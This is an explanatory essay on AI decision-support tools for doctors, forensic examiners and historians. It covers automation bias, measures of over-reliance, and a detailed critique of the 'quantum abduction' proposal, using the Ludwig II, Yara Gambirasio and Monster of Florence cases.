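# AI Reasoning Tools for Experts: Displaying Hypotheses, Presenting Explanations and Limiting Over-Reliance

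## Expert reasoning, decision support and the measurement of reliance

AI reasoning tools for experts help trained people, such as doctors, forensic examiners and historians, explain incomplete or conflicting evidence, while leaving the conclusion to them. These tools are a type of decision support, which is software that gives advice or analysis to a person who makes the decision. Some institutions also require a human in the loop, which means that a person must review, change or approve the output before it takes effect. This requirement achieves little if the person approves whatever the program produces, so researchers have put much of their effort into studying how people respond to good and bad advice.

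The two familiar explanations for the death of King Ludwig II of Bavaria in 1886 are suicide and murder. The deposed king died together with his physician, Dr. Gudden, and witnesses described the bodies in shallow water. Suicide fits the fatalistic tone of Ludwig's letters but doesn't explain the blunt injuries on Gudden's body. Murder explains the injuries and the ministers' hurry to be rid of the king, but does little to explain the letters. Nobody performed a thorough autopsy. *Quantum Abduction* (Pareschi, 2025) used the case to illustrate a design for an AI tool that keeps rival hypotheses under consideration, and arrived at a third account, in which Ludwig resisted his removal, and despair, a struggle and political suppression all contributed to the two deaths. This is a hybrid hypothesis, which combines parts of two or more rival explanations.

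In medicine, AI systems already make suggestions that compete with the expert's own. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing. An OpenAI model, working from the records, correctly pointed to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. Researchers ran the model after the hospital had treated the patient, so no doctor had to decide at the bedside whether to believe it.

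*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an opposite case from a diagnostic exercise in Lahore. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, weakness that grew through the day, and antibodies associated with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested a different disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, and supported it by citing an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received. The researchers had planted the error. A doctor who accepted the AI's diagnosis in both cases would have been right about the patient with lupus but wrong about this one.

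### Abduction in diagnosis, investigation and history

The historian and the doctors are all using abduction, which is reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an everyday example. Tim and Harry had a row that ended their friendship, but someone now sees them jogging together and concludes that they have made up. The facts do not guarantee this conclusion, as they would in a deduction. It also does not rest on observed frequencies alone, as it would in an induction, since nobody has statistics on how often former friends seen jogging together have made up. New information can also undo the conclusion. If Tim and Harry turn out to be former business partners with money still to settle, a reconciliation may no longer be the best explanation.

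"Abduction" has two senses, and the difference matters for what a tool can contribute. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the term, meant forming hypotheses. In his pattern, the first premise is that a surprising fact C has been observed, and the second is that C would be a matter of course if A were true. The conclusion is that there is reason to suspect A. The encyclopedia's supplement, *Peirce on Abduction*, reports Harry Frankfurt's objection that A already appears in the second premise. Someone must have thought of the hypothesis before the inference begins, so the inference cannot be the source of new ideas. Most philosophers now use "abduction" to mean judging hypotheses, by inferring that whichever candidate explanation best explains the evidence is true.

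A well-known weakness of that rule is that it selects only from the candidates somebody has considered. If the true explanation is not among them, the reasoner ends up with what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". If the medical team had listed only failing medication, careful weighing would not have led them to lupus. A tool can correct this if it proposes further candidates, but not if it only ranks the ones it receives.

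A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. *The logic of medical reasoning* (Pietarinen and Stanley, 2025) describes how clinicians work through one. Chest pain that spreads to the shoulders suggests a heart attack, acute pancreatitis or a clot in the lung (abduction). A heart attack should show in the cardiac enzymes and on the electrocardiogram (deduction). The test results then count for or against that diagnosis (induction). Pietarinen and Stanley grant that AI can reduce error in this process but hold that machines do not perform genuine abduction. The lupus case is hard to reconcile with that view, unless "genuine" refers to how an idea arises rather than to its content. The distinction makes little practical difference to a doctor deciding whether to act on the suggestion.

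Criminal investigators start with even less, because they have to think of both the possible charges and the evidence that would bear on each themselves. *Psychological assessment in forensic settings* argues that skilled forensic evaluators already reason abductively but lack an explicit framework for doing so, which makes the skill hard to teach and criticise. Historians work similarly from whatever documents survive, and they can seldom order a new test.

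The professions differ in how soon a decision is due. In one of Pietarinen and Stanley's cases, a 54-year-old man arrived at an emergency room with sudden severe chest pain. The staff first considered a heart attack, but imaging revealed a tear in the aorta that needed immediate treatment. Courts and custody limits largely set the timetable for an investigation. A historian studying Ludwig's death can leave the question open permanently.

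Medical and criminal cases also differ in whether anyone ever learns the truth. In medicine, the later course of the illness often reveals it, and researchers depend on this. In the study behind the lupus case, which first appeared as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), two physicians read the complete records of 79 emergency patients, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis for each. They then graded the lists of diagnoses that the model and two other physicians had made using the information available at three earlier points. At the first point, when a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs a doctor, the model's list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the physicians. The model and the physicians worked separately, so these figures don't measure how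 well a doctor would do with the model's help. Sometimes the answer comes too late for the patient. Two more of Pietarinen and Stanley's patients had rare brain diseases that doctors identified only at autopsy, in one case about 14 years after the first symptoms. Criminal cases can stay open even longer. The "Monster of Florence" killings, eight double murders between 1968 and 1985, remain unresolved. Even a court's verdict can't serve as an independent check on the evidence, because it is itself a judgement on that evidence.

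### Three kinds of tool

Some decision-support tools recommend an answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave 28 pathology experts one such tool, which estimates what percentage of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells. A program that returns a ranked differential diagnosis is also in this group, because its top item works as a recommendation.

Other tools lay out the evidence without giving an answer. Pareschi's discussion of Ludwig's death includes a table that does this, with a row for each of five hypotheses, a column for each of seven observations, and a tick or cross in each cell. A reader can quickly see that suicide explains the joint death and the drowning but not the other five observations.

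A tool may also write an automated synthesis, a single account that combines several pieces of evidence, hypotheses or opinions. Pareschi's design ends with such a synthesis, in which a generative model puts the hybrid hypothesis into ordinary language.

Recommendations, tables and syntheses each carry a different risk for the expert. A recommendation may be wrong, but it is a definite claim that a pathologist can check against the image. A table may leave out an observation or hypothesis that matters, and the omission is easy to miss. A synthesis can hide a contradiction. The Ludwig table lists both "drowning" and "Ludwig did not drown" among its observations, and under "drowning" the combined hypothesis receives both a tick and a cross. Anyone who reads the table will notice this conflict, but could miss it in a fluent paragraph. Real products often combine these forms. The pathology experts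 saw the system's percentage next to example images meant to explain its reasoning and a display of the cells it had detected. But researchers designed the usual measures of reliance for recommendations, and those measures work poorly for tables and syntheses.

### Automation bias, anchoring and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without adequate checking, even against contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, recounts that researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in clinical decision support. Autopilots had not eliminated crashes, partly because imperfect automated guidance made crews complacent. Mosier and Skitka, who introduced the concept, emphasized effort, describing people who used the automated cue instead of searching for information themselves. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues as arguing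 that decision makers given an automated cue are less likely to look for other information or think hard about the information they have. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) emphasized misplaced trust, in which users treat the system's suggestions as infallible and stop being vigilant. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different remedies. Designers should make checking easier if the obstacle is effort, and let users see the system fail if it is misplaced trust.

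Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong automated advice, as when a doctor accepts a machine's false reading of an irregular heartbeat and prescribes a blood thinner. An omission error is missing a problem that the system failed to flag, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because the prescribing software raised no alert. Rosbach and colleagues, following an earlier review of automation bias in medicine, counted only commission errors, which gives a cleaner measurement but leaves out omission errors.

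Anchoring occurs when an early piece of information influences a later judgement. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number draws people's estimates towards it. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on an AI's output as a facet of automation bias, but it can also affect people who don't accept the output. For example, a pathologist may reject an AI's estimate as too high and still give a higher estimate than she would have given alone.

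Researchers aim for appropriate reliance, which means following an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure it. They distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. People can distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it highly without ever having assessed its advice. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, so researchers know much less about appropriate reliance among the professionals for whom many of these tools are built.

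### Why agreement is not over-reliance

Frequent agreement between experts and an AI does not by itself show over-reliance, since a competent expert and a competent tool will often both read the evidence correctly. Even when both are wrong, the expert may have made the mistake unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes every case in which the person's first judgement already matched the advice, because such cases cannot show whether the person relied on it. When either the first judgement or the advice is right, but not both, four outcomes remain.

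| First judgement | Advice | Person keeps the first judgement | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

Counting how often experts agree with a tool can hide whether it helped them. In a hypothetical example, two experts each make 100 yes-or-no judgements and then see a tool's advice, which matches their own answer in 85 cases. Of the 15 disagreements, the expert is right in ten and the tool in five. One expert switches to the tool's answer in the five cases where the tool is right, while the other switches in five cases where it is wrong. Both now agree with the tool in 90 cases out of 100, and both have switched in a third of the disagreements. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines these two quantities as the agreement fraction and the switch fraction, but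 neither distinguishes the expert who used the tool perfectly from the one it only harmed.

Agreement between an expert and an AI can be falsely reassuring. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less. An AI's second opinion may also partly repeat the expert's own if the AI has already seen it. Bihorac reports a trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft that included an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges between physicians and an AI. An AI that had already seen the three diagnoses a physician proposed repeated all of them 48% of the time. If it answered before the physician did, the two lists matched to that extent only 3% of the time.

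### Two measures of reliance

For judgements that are either right or wrong, the main measure of over-reliance is the share of initially correct judgements that wrong advice overturns. In the table, this is the number of over-reliance outcomes divided by the top row's total. The expert who used the tool perfectly scores 0 out of 10, and the other scores 5 out of 10. Many papers report the complement, relative self-reliance, which is the share of those judgements that people keep. The matching figure for the bottom row is the share of initially wrong judgements that right advice corrects. It shows whether someone avoids over-reliance only by ignoring the tool.

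In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 experts judged images alone and then, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's help, making 560 judgements the second time. A judgement counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing. Wrong advice overturned 38 correct judgements, and right advice corrected 29 wrong ones. The paper reports a 7% rate of automation bias, which is 38 out of 560. But the 560 include cases where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so wrong advice could not have overturned a correct judgement in them. The rate must be higher among the remaining cases. The 7% may also overstate the AI's influence, since some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary variation between two estimates of the same image.

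More judgements crossed the threshold for the worse than for the better, and yet the AI reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they worked without a time limit. Both results can hold because most changes in an estimate never cross the 25% line. Numerical judgements therefore call for a measure of their own, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

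Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees the AI's figure of 70%, and settles on 55%. The pathologist has moved 15 of the 30 points towards the AI's figure, so the weight of advice is 15/30, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the advice changed nothing, and 1 means that the person adopted it fully. The weight is negative when someone moves away from the advice and exceeds 1 when someone overshoots it. If the advice equals the initial estimate, the formula divides by zero, so it cannot measure reliance when the two agree.

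The same weight of 0.5 can mean that the advice made the estimate better or worse, depending on the true figure for the tissue. If the true figure is 70%, the pathologist has halved an error of 30 points and would have removed it by following the advice completely. If it is 40%, the first estimate was exact and the advice has created an error of 15 points.

An average weight therefore cannot show bias on its own. Rosbach and colleagues found a mean of 0.51 on a variant of the formula and read it as a moderate degree of anchoring. But they also cite a benchmark by which it is rational to give independent, well-intentioned advice a weight of about one half, and they acknowledge that relying on automation is not undesirable in itself. Their stronger evidence comes from a supplementary analysis, in which the experts still moved towards the AI's figure, though less far, when it was further from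 the truth than their own first estimate. The variant also loses the direction of the change, because it uses absolute distances to keep every score between 0 and 1. A pathologist who reacted to advice of 70% by dropping from 40% to 25% would have a weight of −0.5 on the original formula but a score of 0.25 on the variant, as if the advice had been mildly persuasive.

Both measures require a judgement that the expert recorded before seeing the advice. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* asked 20 clinicians for an unaided differential diagnosis on each case before any tool was available. A hospital that displays the AI's answer together with the scan doesn't collect this judgement. The share of overturned judgements also requires a known correct answer, but the weight of advice does not. A researcher could ask historians how probable they think it is that Ludwig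 killed himself, show them an AI's estimate, and ask again. The researcher could then calculate how far each historian had moved, but not whether the move was in the right direction.

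## A theoretical proposal for combining rival hypotheses and mapping their evidence

Most AI programs for abduction have started with a fixed list of hypotheses, compared each one with the evidence, and discarded the weaker ones until a single explanation remained. Pareschi, of the University of Molise in Italy, thinks this discards rival hypotheses too early, since human experts often keep considering several while they wait for better evidence. The alternative, quantum abduction, gives every hypothesis a weight that can rise and fall. Hypotheses can strengthen or weaken one another, and the process can end by combining them into a hybrid instead of selecting one.

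The name comes from quantum cognition, a field that uses the mathematics of quantum theory to describe human judgement, without claiming that the brain is a quantum system. This mathematics suits some habits that ordinary probability describes poorly. In surveys, for example, the share of people who answer yes to two questions in a row can depend on which question comes first. The "superposition" of suicide and murder describes what the investigator doesn't know about the deaths of Ludwig and Gudden. Only one sequence of events led to those deaths, and Pareschi doesn't claim that an investigator's reasoning changes the past.

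The first preprint, from September 2025, contains a conceptual model, a short formal sketch and some design guidelines, and leaves the full mathematical and computational development for later work. In the version published in *Sci* the same year, Pareschi kept the main case studies and distinguished two uses of the framework. It models how experts think when they make immediate decisions, and in long investigations it turns competition into "co-opetition", in which competing hypotheses strengthen each other.

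### From sentences to weights

An expert using such a tool would first write each hypothesis and each observation as a sentence. A language model such as Sentence-BERT would then convert each sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a point in space. Embeddings of sentences with similar meanings lie in similar directions from the origin.

The next step compares each hypothesis with each observation by cosine similarity:

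similarity = (h · o) / (‖h‖ ‖o‖)

In this formula, h and o are the embeddings of the hypothesis and the observation. The top line multiplies them together number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by their lengths. The answer is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Pareschi treats this similarity as the strength of the evidence. The preprint contains two rules for handling several observations at once. One uses only the best match, so one striking match can outweigh six poor ones. The other adds up all the similarities, so five reports of the same fact count five times.

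Each hypothesis also has an amplitude, written α. The squares of the amplitudes add up to 1, so the squares can serve as weights. Two equally weighted hypotheses each have an amplitude of 0.707, because 0.707 squared is 0.5.

An interference matrix then records how the hypotheses affect one another. A positive entry means that two hypotheses reinforce each other, and a negative entry means that they weaken each other. The software fills in the matrix from the similarity between the hypotheses' own sentences, and experts can correct it afterwards. When an observation arrives, the new amplitude of hypothesis i is

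new αᵢ = αᵢ + η × (eᵢ + Σ Iᵢₖ αₖ)

where eᵢ is the evidence for the hypothesis, Iᵢₖ is the interference between it and another hypothesis k, and the sum runs over all the other hypotheses. The rate η controls how far one observation can move the result. The last step is normalisation, which rescales the amplitudes so that their squares again add up to 1.

The process stops at what Pareschi calls collapse, when the largest weight passes a threshold or someone has to decide. If one hypothesis dominates, it becomes the conclusion. If several still have high amplitudes and reinforce one another, a generative model combines them into a hybrid. The preprint doesn't specify the threshold or explain how to check the hybrid.

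### One update, and then several

Suppose that murder and suicide start with equal amplitudes of 0.707, and that a new observation has a similarity of 0.6 with murder and 0.2 with suicide. The rate is 0.5, and the two hypotheses weaken each other with an interference of −0.4. The new amplitudes are

murder: 0.707 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4 × 0.707) = 0.866

suicide: 0.707 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4 × 0.707) = 0.666

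Their squares are 0.749 and 0.443, which add up to 1.193. Dividing each square by that total gives weights of about 0.63 for murder and 0.37 for suicide. If the interference is +0.4 instead, the weights are about 0.59 and 0.41. With no interference, they would be 0.61 and 0.39. The effect of interference is small after one step, but it grows as more observations with the same similarities arrive.

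| Observations so far | Weight of murder, interference −0.4 | Weight of murder, interference +0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

With negative interference, the tool has nearly ruled out suicide by the fifth observation, much as an older program would have. With positive interference, the weight of murder levels off at about 0.70 and suicide remains possible. If the threshold for collapse were 0.8, the tool would report murder after three observations under negative interference. Under positive interference it would never reach the threshold, and the case would be a candidate for a hybrid hypothesis. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends on the sign of one number, which the software initially guesses from the wording of the two hypotheses.

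The order of the observations also affects the result. Suppose there is no interference, one observation has similarities of 0.6 with murder and 0.2 with suicide, and another has the reverse. The two should cancel out, but the rule rescales the amplitudes after each step, so the observation the expert enters last counts for slightly more, and the hypothesis it favours finishes ahead by 0.525 to 0.475. Quantum cognition is partly meant to describe such order effects in people, but in an investigation they are a defect, because the order in which clues came to light has no bearing on who committed the crime.

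### The Ludwig II table

In the case studies, Pareschi reports only ticks and crosses, with no similarity scores or amplitudes. The table for Ludwig's death is the fullest example, and its last row lists the hybrid as "entangled conflict".

| Hypothesis | Both died | Drowning | Ludwig did not drown | Gudden's injuries | Seizure | Dubious insanity | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
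| Suicide | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Murder | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Struggle | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Medical accident | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Entangled conflict | ✓ | ✓/✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The hybrid gets credit for every observation, with a reservation only about drowning, but its lead over murder is smaller than it looks. The two drowning columns contradict each other, so the highest score a hypothesis can consistently get is six, and murder has five. The one-point difference is the seizure, which nothing in the description of the hybrid explains. In the accompanying text, Pareschi names only four observations that the hybrid covers, and murder already has a tick for each of them: the joint deaths, the injuries, the political pressure and the dubious insanity.

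Some of the crosses are hard to defend. The suicide hypothesis gets one for political pressure, although losing a throne is an obvious reason for despair. Immler, in an encyclopedia of Bavarian history, traces the crisis to the autumn of 1885, when the debts from Ludwig's palace building put the government under strain. Ministers resolved it in June 1886 with the help of Gudden, who declared the king mentally ill. That pressure existed whether Ludwig killed himself, fought with Gudden or was killed by someone else, so it does little to distinguish between the hypotheses. A cross in this table can mean either that a hypothesis conflicts with an observation or merely that it doesn't mention it.

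A historian would also want to know how good each observation is. Some of the fatalistic letters that Pareschi cites went to the composer Richard Wagner, who died in February 1883, so they were at least three years old when the king died. New evidence can turn up very late. Ann Marie Ackermann's *Dr. Gudden's Death Mask as a New Clue* describes how a museum rediscovered a cast of the doctor's face in its attic in 1999. If the cast records the injuries that witnesses had already described, it makes their reports more reliable, but a tool that simply adds up similarities would count the same injuries twice.

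Pareschi offers two new framings of the case, one of which is that somebody staged the suicide as a political cover. The preprint presents this as an example of suicide and murder no longer excluding each other, but a staged suicide is a murder, so the framing doesn't combine the two hypotheses. It is still useful because it explains why evidence of suicide might exist even if Ludwig did not kill himself.

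### The Bossetti–Gambirasio map

Yara Gambirasio was a 13-year-old girl from northern Italy whose body was found in 2011. A court convicted Massimo Bossetti of her murder in 2016, and Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, upheld the conviction. Pareschi accepts that the conviction is legally solid but uses the case to show how a tool could keep doubts visible after a verdict.

An interference map shows which observations strengthen or weaken which hypotheses. In this one, six hypotheses run across the middle, with seven observations above and below them. The first hypothesis is that Bossetti left the DNA and committed the murder. The others are that a relative left it, that a laboratory contaminated the sample, that someone planted the DNA or it arrived indirectly, that decay distorted it, and that the measurement was biased. Black arrows show support and red arrows show opposition,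 with thicker lines for more important links. The map shows strong support for the first hypothesis from the match between Bossetti's nuclear DNA and the sample on the girl's clothing, and from the court ruling that affirmed the match. It shows opposition from two apparent DNA mismatches and from the possibility of contamination.

A map like this appeals to an examiner because it shows the awkward findings on the same page as the strong one, while a written summary might put them in a footnote. But its value depends on whether its arrows are correct, and several of them are doubtful.

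The first mismatch is in the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son. Pareschi writes that the Y chromosome in the sample did not match that of Bossetti's known male relatives. According to press reports, investigators had traced the unknown profile to the family of Giuseppe Guerinoni, a bus driver who died in 1999, and DNA tests identified Guerinoni as Bossetti's biological father. If the prosecution is right, the Y chromosome in the sample should not match that of the male relatives in the family Bossetti grew up in, so this mismatch should not count against guilt.

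The second mismatch involves mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child. The mitochondrial DNA on the clothes did not match Bossetti's maternal line, and there was surprisingly little of it, although it usually survives better than nuclear DNA. Bossetti's lawyers raised these anomalies on appeal, but the Court of Cassation relied on the nuclear DNA. Pareschi cites a news article for that ruling, not the judgment or a laboratory report.

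The accompanying table gives the relative hypothesis a tick for the nuclear match and for both mismatches, but the genetics don't support this. A full nuclear profile distinguishes brothers unless they are identical twins. A brother with the same mother would also have her mitochondrial DNA, so the mitochondrial mismatch would count against him just as it counts against Bossetti. The preprint describes the two hypotheses as sharing "semantic overlap" because both involve a nuclear match. They do overlap in meaning, but a geneticist would treat them as very different claims.

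Two of the seven "observations" are not observations of the crime. One is the possibility of contamination, which restates the contamination hypothesis and so naturally supports it. The other is the court's ruling, which rests on the DNA match that already has its own arrow. Suppose the match makes it 1,000 times more credible than before that Bossetti, and not a stranger, left the sample. If the examiner then counts the ruling as a further factor of ten, the total becomes 10,000 without any new fact about the clothing. Someone who hasn't seen the evidence may learn something from the ruling, but it adds very little for an examiner who has already counted that evidence.

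Counting ticks would be even worse, because guilt has two out of seven, the joint lowest score, while measurement bias has five. The map partly corrects this by drawing stronger links as thicker lines, which a table of equal ticks doesn't do.

The map also leaves out the links between hypotheses, which are what distinguish quantum abduction from a simple evidence matrix, a grid of hypotheses against evidence. Its legend allows arrows only from observations to hypotheses, although in the theory hypotheses also affect one another. An examiner could not see from the map that the software had, for example, treated contamination and measurement bias as mutually reinforcing, and so could not correct the setting that may decide between a single answer and a hybrid.

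### Similar wording is not evidential support

The method's weakest step is using cosine similarity as evidence. "Ludwig drowned" and "Ludwig did not drown" are about the same man and the same event, so their embeddings are likely to be close together. Both would count in favor of the hypothesis that Ludwig drowned himself, although one refutes it. Simple methods that add up word meanings cannot tell "Mary hit John" from "John hit Mary". Models such as Sentence-BERT improve on this by taking word order into account, but they still measure how similar two sentences are, not whether one supports the other.

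Similarity scores can also underrate strong evidence, which often shares no vocabulary with the hypothesis it supports. A doctor links a history of lupus to a heart problem through medical knowledge, and a similarity score may or may not reflect that link. Scores will also tend to be positive, because most sentences in a single case file are about the same people and events. Evidence against a hypothesis will therefore usually add to its amplitude, though by less than evidence for it. The crosses and red arrows in the case studies must then have another source, presumably a person's judgement.

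The same problem does more damage in the interference matrix, because rival hypotheses often differ by a single word. "Bossetti left the DNA and killed her" and "Bossetti left the DNA but did not kill her" cannot both be true, but the sentences are nearly identical, so a matrix built from similarity would make them reinforce each other. Pareschi lets experts mark which hypotheses exclude one another. This is a sensible safeguard, but it leaves the most important judgement to the expert.

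For this step, a designer could instead prompt a language model to estimate how likely each observation would be if a given hypothesis were true, and to give a reason that the expert can check. The estimate could still be wrong, but it would be an estimate of the relevant quantity, which similarity is not.

### Why hybrids fit too easily

An author can always make a hybrid hypothesis fit the evidence by finding some hypothesis that explains each observation and adding it to the mixture. The Monster of Florence case illustrates this risk. In the eight double murders, according to Pareschi, the killer or killers used a .22 calibre Beretta with the same type of bullet every time, while witnesses reported a white Volkswagen Beetle, a dark Citroën and a grey Mercedes near the scenes. A single killer would explain the gun but not the cars, while several independent killers would explain only the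 cars. The preprint's sample synthesis combines these hypotheses, with a travelling killer committing the core attacks and local imitators inspired by them.

If one pistol was used in all eight episodes, the imitators would have needed to get hold of it, and this seemingly complete hybrid doesn't explain how. A much more ordinary explanation is that some of the cars had nothing to do with the murders. The design leaves little room for that answer because it favors keeping every observation, and an account that finds a role for every stray report will usually be wrong about some of them. One of the listed observations is even that people have proposed ritual networks or international killers without verifying them.

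The conjunction rule of probability theory guards against this. It holds that two claims can never be more probable together than either one is alone. For example, it is more probable that somebody imitated the killer than that somebody imitated the killer and used the killer's gun. People break the rule easily. In a well-known experiment, participants read about Linda, a politically active former student, and most of them judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. The extra detail fit the description, which made the less probable statement seem more likely.

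Quantum cognition is partly an attempt to model such judgements, which creates a difficulty for tools built on it. Pareschi recommends quantum abduction as more faithful to human reasoning, but a forensic examiner would rather have a tool that avoids the human mistakes a psychologist wants a model to reproduce.

A hybrid can still be more probable than its rivals under this rule. "Suicide alone" and "suicide combined with a struggle" exclude each other, so either could be the more probable. But the combination can't be more probable than the broader claim that suicide played some part. How much each added claim lowers the probability depends on how the claims are connected. Four independent claims that each have a probability of 0.5 have only about a 0.06 chance of all being true. Ludwig's despair, his resistance and the ministers' pressure are not independent, since the pressure could have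 caused the other two, so their combination is more credible than it would be if they were unrelated.

### The same problem in Bayesian terms

Bayesian reasoning already provides a way to weigh a hybrid hypothesis against simpler ones. Each hypothesis has a prior, its probability before the new evidence, and a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Multiplying the two and dividing by the sum of these products across all the hypotheses gives the posterior, the hypothesis's probability after the evidence.

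Suppose two simple hypotheses each have a prior of 0.475, and a hybrid has a prior of 0.05 because it requires more to have happened. The evidence is unlikely under each simple hypothesis, with a likelihood of 0.1, but fits the hybrid well, with a likelihood of 0.6.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alone | 0.475 | 0.1 | 0.0475 | 0.38 |
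| Second alone | 0.475 | 0.1 | 0.0475 | 0.38 |
| Hybrid | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

The hybrid fits the evidence six times as well as either rival but still comes last, although its probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.24. A second, independent piece of evidence with the same likelihoods would raise it to about 0.65, well ahead of both rivals. An investigator would want a complicated theory to need more than one good fit before it became the leading hypothesis.

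Pareschi criticises Bayesian methods for choosing among a fixed list of hypotheses and ending with the single most probable one. The second half of that criticism doesn't fit the example, where all three hypotheses remain at the end and the investigator can report them all. Choosing one is a separate decision. The criticism also applies poorly to set-covering, an older approach from medical diagnosis that looks for the smallest set of causes that explains all the findings. If a patient has two diseases, the answer is a set of two, which is already a composite explanation.

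The complaint about the fixed list is stronger, because Bayes' rule cannot propose a hypothesis that nobody has thought of. Quantum abduction does have a step that generates new combinations, but in its formulas the hybrid appears only at the end and has no amplitude of its own, so it is never tested against the evidence. The Ludwig table includes the hybrid as a competitor but does not penalize it for its extra claims. A tool could combine the strengths of both approaches by having a generative model propose the hybrid and then scoring it against the simpler accounts.

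Using likelihoods would also have shown the problem with the drowning columns. Under any hypothesis, the probabilities that Ludwig drowned and that he did not must sum to 1. An author who gives the hybrid 0.9 for one must give it 0.1 for the other, so the hybrid cannot get credit for both. A vague account compatible with every result must divide its probability among them, leaving little for each.

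The weak point of the Bayesian version is its numbers, since nobody has statistics on deposed kings who die with their psychiatrists. If the hybrid in the example had been given a prior of 0.2, with 0.4 for each rival, its posterior would have been 0.6 and the order would have reversed. A historian who distrusts the original prior can reasonably distrust the result. But the disputed assumption is a visible number, which a colleague can challenge and change. The corresponding assumption in quantum abduction is harder to see because it is built into the interference matrix and the wording of the sentences.

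### When keeping rivals alive helps

The concern behind the proposal is reasonable, and the preprint illustrates it with a medical case. A young man arrived at an emergency room with rapidly worsening paralysis. He had either botulism, which requires an antitoxin, or Guillain–Barré syndrome or its Miller Fisher variant, which doctors treat with immunoglobulin or plasma exchange. The early tests conflicted. According to Pareschi, the team treated him for both possibilities until a confirmatory test settled the diagnosis, and an AI assistant that followed the case arrived at the same plan.

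Settling on the more likely diagnosis could have killed this patient. The doctors were uncertain between two ordinary diagnoses and chose a treatment that was safe under both, as standard decision theory recommends. Even if botulism has a probability of only 0.3, giving the antitoxin makes sense when a delay could be fatal and an unnecessary dose would do comparatively little harm. The doctors didn't need a hybrid hypothesis, because nobody thought the patient had a mixture of the two diseases. A tool that displayed only its top diagnosis would have hidden the reason for the second treatment. That is a good reason to show both diagnoses, and it doesn't depend on interference.

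The history of continental drift supports a similar conclusion. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass. Most geologists rejected the idea, partly because he could not explain what moved them, and it gained acceptance only in the 1960s, when researchers found evidence that the sea floor was spreading. Plate tectonics kept Wegener's claim that continents move, gave it a better mechanism, and rejected the claim that they stay still. That makes it easier to see as a win for his position than as a merger of the two, as Pareschi describes it. Geologists were wrong to dismiss Wegener, but combining his theory with its opposite would not have been an improvement.

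Some true explanations are composite. In Agatha Christie's *Murder on the Orient Express*, which the preprint uses as a literary example, the detective Poirot cannot solve the case by looking for a single guilty passenger, because a group of them committed the murder together. This solution is convincing because it is specific. The killers share a motive, and the different types of wound are what one would expect from several attackers. The solution also rules out many possibilities, such as the involvement of a passenger with no connection to the victim's earlier crime. The Florence synthesis, by contrast, names no imitator and no episode that an imitator committed, and it would look much the same if the evidence had been different.

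Unlike Bayes' rule, the amplitude rule can restore a hypothesis whose weight has fallen to 0. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so a prior of exactly 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence, whereas the amplitude rule adds to the amplitude. Suppose a discarded hypothesis has no weight and its only rival has all of it. At the same rate of 0.5 and with no interference, an observation with a similarity of 0.6 to the discarded hypothesis and 0.2 to its rival would bring the discarded one back to a weight of about 0.07. This would help an investigator who had ruled something out by mistake, but a suspect with a proven alibi would also regain weight whenever a new document used similar words. A simpler remedy is to keep Bayes' rule and assign a prior of 0 only to hypotheses that are impossible.

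### No test with users

Quantum abduction is still at the design stage. In the preprint, Pareschi describes it as a support for experts and calls for "cognitive compatibility", meaning that its maps and hybrids should suit the way experts reason. The outlook proposes future work on a toolkit in which experts could enter their hypotheses, view a map and receive a written synthesis. The preprint reports no tests with users, and none appear to have followed. In April 2026, the university's record of the published article showed no citations in Scopus, a large index of academic literature.

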